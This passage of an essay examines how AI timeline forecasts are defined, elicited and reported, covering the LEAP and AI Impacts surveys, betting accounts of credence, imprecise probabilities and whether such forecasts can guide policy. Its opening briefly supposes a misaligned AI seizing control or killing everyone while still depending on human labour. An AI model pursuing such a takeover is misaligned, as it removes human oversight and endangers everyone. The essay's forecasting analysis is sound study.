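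The proposal suits Cotra's purpose of forecasting whether AI could take over the world, because a misaligned AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would also end its own existence. But AI could take control while still relying on people for physical work, so the milestone would come too late to signal when to start safety measures. The milestone also depends on what people choose to build, since humans might keep running the power plants and chip factories even after AI could run them all. Cotra expects the companies involved to automate within a couple of years of being able to. She regards doubt about this as a real disagreement about the future, which the definition helps to expose.

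Even this event would be hard to date precisely. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and a few people still help here and there, so nobody can be sure whether the AI systems could manage without human help.

People who agree on an event can still disagree about when it will happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it was nearly imminent, while Lee thought it might never happen. They discussed the abilities of humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers have never written down, among other things. Their shared definition made it easier to see that they disagreed about the world rather than about what the term meant.

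### As fast as possible, or as things will really go

Two people who agree on the event may still make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do. The AI Futures Project's forecasters did so until August 2026, when the group settled on forecasting progress at full technical speed. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for delays with non-technical causes, but the forecasters had thought little about such delays, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Their published dates therefore rested on different assumptions, though readers would naturally compare them.

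The group considered a full-speed forecast more informative than estimating the chances of various slowdowns. LEAP's question doesn't assume full-speed progress, so its experts' dates should include any delays they expect from regulation or other causes. This may explain part of the difference between the two groups' dates.

The assumption matters more if a slowdown is a serious possibility. In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028 if current trends continued. But Wiblin argued that the benefits of slowing down would soon begin to outweigh the downsides, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis all wanted the world to become able to coordinate a pause. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort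 to create ways to manage the pace of AI development. If these efforts succeed, AI research could become automatable well before anyone automates it.

Suppose the invented forecaster's distribution, with its median of 10 years, describes development at full speed, and the forecaster gives a 30% chance that governments will soon impose a halt that adds 10 years to the wait. The chance of arrival within 10 years is then 0.7 × 50% = 35%, since nothing can arrive in that time if there is a halt. The median moves from 10 years to about 14. The forecaster could honestly give either number without any change in beliefs, depending on whether the question assumes development at full speed.

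This calculation assumes that a halt is equally likely whether AI would otherwise have arrived early or late. But governments may well be more likely to act if progress is alarmingly fast. A halt would then mostly delay the early arrivals, and the median would move further than calculated.

Which answer is better depends on who is asking. An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen without a slowdown, and a forecast that already includes the official's likely decision would be confusing. A person saving for retirement has no control over government policy and needs a forecast of what will happen. To use the AI Futures Project's dates, that person has to add an estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

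### If it happens at all

LEAP's dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely that was, and then in which year they would expect AGI if it happened. The median expert gave it an 80% chance. If it did happen, the experts' medians were a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

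The second set of answers applies only to the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance by each date, those percentages have to be multiplied by 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of the century | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years. Linear interpolation puts it at about 2057. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than the published year. The institute's heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which readers could easily take to mean that the experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

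The calculation treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's beliefs, which can give the wrong result. Suppose three experts put the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. If it does, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 20%, 90% and 50%, respectively. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 19%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 25%. An exact figure for LEAP would require multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

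The event also depends on the experts' own future opinions, because the question was whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists according to the definition. This avoids the need for a single exam covering every occupation, but each forecaster has to predict both the technology and how other panelists will judge it. The panelists may take years to agree that AI outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, especially if it has an obvious weakness in one of them. They may also apply different standards. A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile. If an AI met the full definition in 2045 but only 40% of the panel accepted this before 2049, the event would be dated 2049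 at the earliest.

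## Is there a precise probability in a person's mind to report?

After agreeing with the questioner on an event and its conditions, a forecaster still has to come up with a number. Few people who say "50% by 2035" already had that figure in mind. They think about the question, weigh conflicting considerations, and settle on a number that sounds about right. This raises the question of whether they have reported a belief or invented one. One long-standing answer is that a belief can have a definite strength even if the person has never put a number on it, because the strength shows in what they would choose.

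### Beliefs as prices

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti separately proposed measuring beliefs by the bets people are willing to make. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI exists by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 50% would buy the ticket at any price below $50 and sell it at any price above. On this account, having a credence of 50% means being disposed to trade this way. A person could have that disposition without ever having thought of a number, just as a series of offers would soon reveal what you would pay for your neighbour's bicycle, even if you had never considered it.

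The account also explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone values a ticket on AGI by the end of 2030 at $40 and a ticket on AGI by the end of 2035 at $30. A trader can sell them the 2030 ticket for $40, buy the 2035 ticket for $30, and keep the $10 difference. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, both tickets pay and the payments cancel out. If it arrives between 2031 and 2035, the trader collects another $100. If it arrives later or never, neither ticket pays. The person loses at least $10 in every case. Such a set of trades is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that one can be constructed against anyone whose prices break the rules of probability.

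"50% by 2035" therefore has a definite meaning, even though AGI can arrive only once and so has no frequency to count. But it is hard to measure a credence in AGI with real money, because the ticket's price depends on more than the buyer's beliefs. A buyer at the end of 2026 would have to wait nine years for the ticket to pay, and if they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, they would pay about $32 for it, not $50. AGI may also change what money is worth. If it makes goods so plentiful that a dollar matters only half as much to the buyer, the price falls to about $16, and an observer who mistook the price for a credence would report 16%. If AGI kills everyone, the ticket is worthless because nobody can collect. On the other hand, a buyer who expects to lose their job to AI might pay extra for the ticket as insurance.

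Replacing the price with a comparison solves part of the problem. We can ask the forecaster to choose between $100 at the end of 2035 if AGI exists and $100 on the same day if a coin lands heads. Interest no longer matters, but the value of money still does. If a dollar is worth half as much after AGI, someone who is indifferent between the two prizes has a credence of two-thirds, not one-half, because they need a higher chance of winning to make up for the less valuable prize.

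People who expect a catastrophe can bet on it by taking their winnings in advance. For example, a sceptic pays $100 now, and the believer pays back $200 in ten years if the catastrophe hasn't happened. If the believer values money now and money later equally, accepting the bet shows that their credence in the catastrophe is above 50%. But if a dollar in ten years is worth only 60 cents to them today, they should accept at any credence above about 17%, so accepting may show only that they want a loan.

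Ramsey knew that money was a crude measure and built his theory on how much people value outcomes. In that form, the definition of credence holds despite all these complications. In practice, it is still difficult to infer someone's beliefs from their actions, because an observer first has to know what that person wants.

### A forecaster who would not name a year

In December 2021, Yudkowsky published an imaginary dialogue attacking Cotra's report and earlier forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. In one of those forecasts, made in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the date also depends on how much researchers know about building minds and how much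 computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argued that nobody can plot either of these on a graph, and that the correct answer in Moravec's day was "I don't know".

Yudkowsky would not name a year for AGI. He thought that naming years harms people's thinking, and he feared that his "verbalized probabilities" would be "stupider than" his intuitions. He also found timelines bad for his mental health and worried that other people might cope less well. Still, he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050. He had never tried to make his brain produce a median, but he accepted that he must have some implicit distribution, or else be acting incoherently and defeating his own purposes.

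Yudkowsky accepted the betting account but still refused to give a number, because he doubted that he could translate his intuition into one well. A person can plan sensibly from a feeling that they describe badly, and their plans may get worse if they start relying on the description. Refusing to give a number mostly hurts other people, who can't combine an unstated intuition with their own evidence and will find it hard to say later whether it was right.

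One commenter tried to work out the number anyway, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's later attack on Open Philanthropy's timelines. The evidence was:

- the 2021 concession that the median was well before 2050
- a December 2022 tweet saying that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten, which the commenter took to mean September 2028 or 2029
- a March 2023 article about parents who expected their daughter not to grow up, which pointed to about 2035
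- bets at up to 40% on the play-money site Manifold that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030.

The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's median was 2029, with very wide uncertainty on both sides, and asked whether he would like people to call this "Yudkowsky's doctrine of AGI in 2029". The commenter's point was that Yudkowsky had treated Cotra's median of about 2050 this way, although her distribution was also wide.

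Similarly, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

These remarks make a median after 2050 hard to believe, but they don't establish a median of 2029. Most of them are about human extinction, which could come years after AGI or not at all. "A fair chance" of surviving until kindergarten might mean 30% or 70%, and in the same tweet Yudkowsky guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long. He also made the remarks over more than a year, during which his beliefs may have changed. The Manifold bets look more exact, but nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will be wiped out, even in play money. A trader might buy to sell at a higher price later, or just to make a point.

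His career is even weaker evidence about dates. Someone who spends decades warning about AI may think it will arrive soon, or may think there is a small chance of that and care a great deal about the outcome. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority because of a 10% chance of AI arriving within 20 years. A person's actions can rule out some probability distributions, but many others would have led to the same actions.

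### Evidence that rules out some numbers but doesn't choose one

Many philosophers reject the assumption made so far that an implicit number exists, however hard it is to find. They think people often have no exact credence, and shouldn't have one when the evidence is poor.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that credences should be precise, but first explains the appeal of the opposite view. If a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of several thousand tosses, your credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 83%. If you are asked whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, you know almost nothing, but 50% is clearly right. Now suppose a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics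 on such bags and no symmetry to use. An answer of 54% seems no better than 18%, and a cleverer person with the same evidence could not choose any better.

The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs better than a single function does. The set is often compared to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion that the evidence doesn't exclude, and the person believes whatever the members agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that each member updates separately on new evidence, and that the range of the members' answers to one question captures only part of what the person believes.

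For AI timelines, the committee might consist of members who all have lognormal distributions with a sigma of 1, like the invented forecaster's, and whose medians cover every value from 6 to 18 years after the end of 2026 (2032 to 2044). All the members reject a median of 2060, but the committee has no view on whether 2040 is a better median than 2041. The member with the earliest median gives a 66% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, and the member with the latest gives 24%. Someone with these beliefs would buy the $100 ticket for less than $24 and sell it for more than $66, but their beliefs don't settle whether to trade at prices in between.

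Having imprecise credences is different from being very uncertain. The original invented forecaster had an 80% interval of more than 30 years but still had an exact median of 10 years. A person with imprecise credences has no exact median. Offering a slightly larger prize can reveal the difference. Someone whose credence is exactly 50% is indifferent between winning $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and winning $100 on a coin toss, so adding a dollar to the coin prize should make them choose the coin toss. Someone whose credence runs from 24% to 66% will probably still be undecided.

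A very wide, precise distribution can't express the same lack of knowledge, because every precise distribution over dates implies strong claims about some of them. In an example from Yudkowsky's dialogue, a median of 50,000 years from now looks extremely modest, but it tends to imply about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is a bold belief.

In another online discussion, a critic of precise timeline models suggested that someone wavering between 40 and 50 for a quantity in a model, with no reason to prefer either, should keep the whole range. The critic did trust a rough sense that AI is progressing too fast for a median of 2060 to be reasonable. Public opinion on timelines also spans a range. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes a debate running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with only people who expect current methods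 to fail giving later dates. However, as with pooled survey answers, a spread across many people doesn't show that any one of them has imprecise credences.

Representing a belief as a set of probability distributions also requires a rule for which distributions belong in the set. If the evidence doesn't favor a median of 2040 over one of 2041, it is hard to see how it could justify including 2044 and excluding 2045. Defenders of this approach can reply that the edges of the range are vague too. That seems true of most people's beliefs, but it means a reported range of 24–66% is more exact than the belief behind it.

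### Two bets and a free five dollars

Elga thinks that perfectly rational people always have precise credences, because there is no good account of how anyone with imprecise ones should act. The argument uses two bets, which work for any claim. Elga's example is rain, with a credence of 10–80%, but AGI by the end of 2035 will do as well:

| | AGI by the end of 2035 | No AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
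| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone offers you Bet A and then, immediately after you decide whether to take it, Bet B. You know in advance that you'll get both offers, your opinion about AGI won't change in between, and you care only about money, with every dollar worth the same to you. Declining both bets would be foolish, because accepting both guarantees you $5.

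Nobody with a precise credence will make this mistake. If your credence in AGI by 2035 is *x*, the expected value of Bet A is 15 − 25*x* dollars, which is positive when *x* is below 60%. The expected value of Bet B is 25*x* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *x* is above 40%. Every value of *x* is below 60% or above 40%, so at least one bet is always worth taking.

If your credence is 24–66%, the committee members disagree about both bets. Bet A has an expected value of $9 at 24% and −$1.50 at 66%, while Bet B has an expected value of −$4 at 24% and $6.50 at 66%. The natural rule is that you may do anything that at least one member recommends. But this rule allows you to decline Bet A on the advice of a member at 66%, and a moment later decline Bet B on the advice of a member at 24%, even though taking both bets would have guaranteed you $5.

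Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is to act on the midpoint of the range, which is 45% here. You would then value the $100 ticket at exactly $45, but evidence too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45% is surely too vague to justify that price. Another is for declining Bet A to remove from your committee everyone who would have accepted it, leaving only members who will accept Bet B. But then your opinion about AGI would change because of what you did, without new evidence, which Elga compares to becoming confident that it will rain because you put on a poncho.

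The last group of proposals assesses the two choices together. On one proposal, anyone who declines Bet A must plan to accept Bet B and stick to the plan. On another, each refusal is acceptable by itself, but the sequence of two refusals is irrational. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She can rationally decline Bet B if nobody has offered her Bet A. If she has already declined Bet A, the possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same, and so are her beliefs about the claim. Elga concludes that she can rationally decline Bet B in that situation too.

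### How defenders of imprecision reply

Some accept that declining both bets can be rational, the conclusion Elga finds absurd. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that it can be, because a rational person need not use the same probability distribution in two separate decisions.

Others follow a cautious rule that avoids the loss. They judge each option by its worst expected value across the committee. Offered either bet alone, they decline, because the worst value is −$1.50 for Bet A and −$4 for Bet B, compared with zero for doing nothing. But if they know that both bets are coming, they can think ahead. They would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, because the two together guarantee $5, but would decline Bet B after declining Bet A. The first decision is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets.

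Elga originally thought this rule failed too. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that it escapes the argument, but pointed out that it has the odd result of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid learning relevant information. A funder who followed it might pay not to see a new timelines report, which is hard to defend.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, has a more general objection to replies that rely on thinking ahead. Suppose you glimpse a large jar of sweets and can win it by saying correctly whether it holds at least 150. Your answer might easily have been different, depending on your mood or a coin toss. Mahtani thinks this instability is characteristic of an imprecise credence. Someone with a range of 24–66% might buy the $100 ticket for $45 at ten o'clock and refuse it at five past, with no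 new evidence. If so, they can't predict what they will do about Bet B, and so can't do the calculation above. But Mahtani thinks imprecise credences might still be defended, because the rules about plans and sequences could allow unstable betting in general while forbidding people to decline both bets, if someone can answer Elga's point about Sally.

Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that precise credences also have a problem, because they represent suspended judgement badly.

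A commenter, Evan, made a similar reply without any special theory under *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum post about Elga's paper. Evan would refuse 2:1 odds on either of two unknown sports teams, but would take both bets if they were offered together. Someone who knows that both bets are on offer has four options (A, B, both or neither), and can rule out "neither" without thinking about probabilities. This is sound advice, though Elga could ask what happens if Evan chooses B alone, declines A, and then wavers when B is offered. Evan's answer was that rational people don't change their minds without new information, which is close to the rule about plans.

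The same problem exists outside philosophy. Suppose a funder can support two projects that cost 10 units each. One returns 25 units if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing if it doesn't, and the other does the opposite. A funder who considers them in separate meetings might reject both as too speculative, although together they are certain to make a profit of 5. Considering them together would solve the problem without anyone having to estimate the chance of AGI by 2035. But an organisation makes hundreds of decisions over several years, often through different people, and can't compare them all at once. Using a single probability throughout is a simple way to keep those decisions consistent.

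This is a good reason to adopt a number, but it doesn't show that the number was in anyone's mind beforehand. Elga also allows that the same evidence may permit more than one precise credence, so two perfectly rational people could look at everything known about AI and report medians of 2035 and 2042. Precise numbers are also easier to grade. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no scoring rule for imprecise credences has the property that makes honest reporting the best policy for precise ones.

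### Is a number like this fit for governments to use?

A person can use a somewhat arbitrary number to organise their own life. But when a government relies on one to place burdens on other people, those people may ask where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI lack the justification this requires. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

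One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and we can't infer from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. There is no such theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which produces estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

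Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. The written explanations contained much speculation and few quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such forecasts, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, because it couldn't justify the restriction to the people it burdens.

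Earlier in 2024, Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, defended giving probabilities to one-off events. In one of his examples, experts study whether people can land on Mars before 2050 and conclude that it is unlikely. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. Phrases such as "very unlikely" help a little, but a percentage is clearer and avoids follow-up questions.

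Alexander also argues that some people's numbers are demonstrably better than others'. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. If about 17% of the events to which the team gives a 17% chance actually happen, an oil trader who relies on its figures will do better than one who picks figures at random. The figures would be just as useful if we refused to call them probabilities.

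Alexander argues that a probability isn't meant to show how much someone knows, in reply to the complaint that nobody knows enough about AI to give a number. In his example, you should give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the 50% can ask.

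When people give AI timelines, it is worth asking how much new evidence would change their estimates. Ten heads in a row should barely change your opinion of a coin you know to be fair, but should change it a lot if you suspected a bias. Likewise, of two people who give a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, one might move to 80% after a single impressive new model while the other hardly moves. For a coin whose bias is unknown, Joyce would give a range of probabilities instead of 50%, which would make some of this difference visible in the answer.

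Alexander's claim that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50% has an implausible consequence when the question is about dates. Such a person would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and also a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, which implies a zero chance of its arriving between 2036 and 2045. Alexander adds that in reality everyone knows something relevant, and forecasters of AGI have to use what they know to decide how to spread their probability over the years.

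Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander less than their titles suggest. They largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts of extinction. They argue that these forecasts are too poorly supported for public policy.

Some of their points apply only to extinction or other very rare events. They calculate that it could take around a hundred million forecasts to show that someone who never goes below 1% is overestimating far smaller risks. This is a serious problem if the true risk might be one in a million, but not for someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035. Nobody would be alive to check a correct forecast of extinction, but people can check a forecast of AGI by 2035 once that year has passed, if they can agree on what counts as AGI.

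Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about theory applies directly to dates for AGI. Their example is the attempt to predict how much computing power AGI will need by estimating how much the brain uses, and Cotra based her timeline on calculations of this kind. The lack of similar past events is also a problem for dates, though a smaller one. Nobody has built AGI before, but AI systems pass lesser milestones every year, and they accept that success in predicting those milestones is some evidence of skill at predicting later ones. Alexander's argument from track records is also weaker for distant dates, because Samotsvety's results on questions that resolve within a year or two give much more reason to trust its forecasts about AI in 2028 than about 2045.

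For milestones, Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about definitions. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

The need for justification depends on how a government uses the forecast. An official can use a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 to start planning help for displaced workers without every reasonable citizen accepting the figure. But if the official uses it to ban the release of open models, those affected are owed an explanation, and the forecasters' feeling that the figure was about right would not be enough.

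## How much do wording and arithmetic change what a survey reports?

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work, and described the event in two ways. One was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098.

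Both dates appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026). Someone who was 25 when the survey ran would be 43 at the first date and 99 at the second.

### Who answers, and what they answer

These are the latest results of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times.

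| Round | Researchers included | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at such venues. The replies were also 21 months old when the report appeared. Todd (2026) noted in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by then AI had already done some things the respondents expected later, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics, for which their median forecast was about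 2054.

AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL. Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve, in one of two formats. A random half get the fixed-probabilities format and say how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years format and give the chance that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

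The survey assigns question versions at random, so the groups should be alike on average, and any large difference in their answers comes from the question rather than the people. The questions have barely changed since 2016, so the fall from 45 years to 18 probably reflects a real change in what researchers expect, although different people answered each time. The survey is better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of the date itself.

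### Asking for a year or for a probability

Adamczewski published the raw answers from the 2023 round, before any curve fitting. The medians were:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
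| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

The researchers asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The format alone moved the median date from about 2043 to about 2063.

The same thing happened with other milestones. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when it asked other researchers for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

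The conflict appears only when we compare the groups, so no respondent could have noticed it. Each format gives respondents either a number of years or a probability and has them fill in the other, which may partly explain the difference. Someone with no firm view who reads "within 10 years" may feel that this is soon and type a low number. Someone who reads "90%" has to accept that the chance will get that high, and decides only when it will. This would explain why fixed-years questions tend to produce later forecasts, but it is a guess that the medians can't confirm.

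AI Impacts handles this problem by combining answers from the two formats. The 2047 estimate for HLMI in its 2023 survey is therefore a compromise between the earlier and later dates that respondents gave.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that in the 2023 round, the combined date for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 69 years later. Among researchers who named years, the raw median for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years away, sooner than the 70 years for even a 50% chance of FAOL.

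The researchers' answers put FAOL later than HLMI, but FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. FAOL might even arrive a little earlier, because some tasks aren't part of anybody's job, and because FAOL requires only that somebody could build the machines.

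Both definitions tell respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues wrote that they didn't know what accounted for the gap, and AI Impacts still couldn't explain it after the 2024 round. There are several possible explanations.

Only the HLMI questions tell respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Researchers who answered about FAOL may have allowed for a war or other disaster that stops progress. If the two groups had the same beliefs apart from this instruction, the chance of FAOL within 20 years would be at least 30% multiplied by the chance of no disruption in that time. For the result to be as low as 2%, the chance of no disruption could be at most about 7%, so the researchers would have to think that a disaster large enough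 to halt AI was at least about 93% likely within 20 years. This calculation treats each group's medians as one person's beliefs, but the figure is so extreme that the instruction can explain only a small part of the gap.

Another possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the researchers really expected people to have AI that does everything better and then make little use of it for several generations. They might, if they imagined governments and customers keeping AI out of certain jobs. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions more readily than "task" does. If so, 2098 is partly a forecast of when society will let machines do the work. Even then, the transition would be very slow compared with the roughly 10 years Scott Alexander allows for adoption.

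The order of the questions may also matter. Respondents answer questions about particular occupations before the FAOL question, but not before the HLMI question. Someone who has just thought about how a machine would replace a surgeon may be more alert to the hardest jobs, and the hardest job determines the date of full automation. The answers about retail salespeople fit this explanation. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace them within 20 years, but the median for all occupations in the same period was 2%. The HLMI question covers "every task", however, which includes a surgeon's tasks. If question order is the cause, HLMI respondents were thinking of typical tasks and overlooked the hardest ones, so their date is too early. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the occupation questions for a random half of the FAOL group.

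Finally, some people deny that the two events are nearly the same. A researcher who helped write the first report from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, said in a forum discussion that equating tasks with occupations is "reasonably disputed". Marking an essay and explaining fractions are tasks, but a teacher's job also includes noticing which child has stopped trying and deciding what to do about it. A respondent who takes "task" to mean something short and well defined can expect HLMI decades before FAOL without contradiction. On that reading, though, HLMI is a less demanding milestone than most readers of the 2042 date will imagine.

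Which date to doubt depends on which explanation is right. If the FAOL group was thinking about adoption, 2098 is too late as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If the HLMI group forgot about surgeons, 2042 is too early.

Most readers never face this choice, because they see only one of the dates. When AI Impacts announced the 2022 round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, it gave 2059 for HLMI and admitted that it had "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL, which had been much later in 2016. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 round. Of the seven that reported a date for either event, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but RAND's review of AGI forecasts also summarised the round with the HLMI date.

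### Percentages, odds and other people's opinions

The format in which a survey asks for a probability can change the answer, even when the event is the same. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. When respondents gave a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave odds of "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this result as proof that wording can change answers enormously.

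The LEAP author replied that the post confused two problems. The author thinks the extinction result shows how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, while framing effects are mostly about how a question is phrased. AI Impacts' own survey gives this some support. Its 2023 round asked about extinction and similarly bad outcomes in several wordings, and the share of respondents who gave the outcome at least a 10% chance ranged only from 38% to 51%.

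For AI timelines, very small probabilities arise mainly at early dates. The median researcher gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years. If the survey had asked for odds, the same person might have written 1 in 300 or 1 in a million. The difference hardly affects an ordinary average of the group's answers, but it can greatly change other kinds of average.

Answers to a clear question can also be misreported. In 2025, LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, they predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and others repeated it, including the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

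Two invented panelists show why the expected share of a panel choosing an answer can't be read as the probability that most of the panel will choose it. One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. The other is certain that progress will be mixed, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid while most call it moderate. On average, both expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". But the first sees a 23% chance that most panelists will choose it, and the second sees none. The first might also reasonably have answered 0%, the most likely share. The forum post compares this to forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

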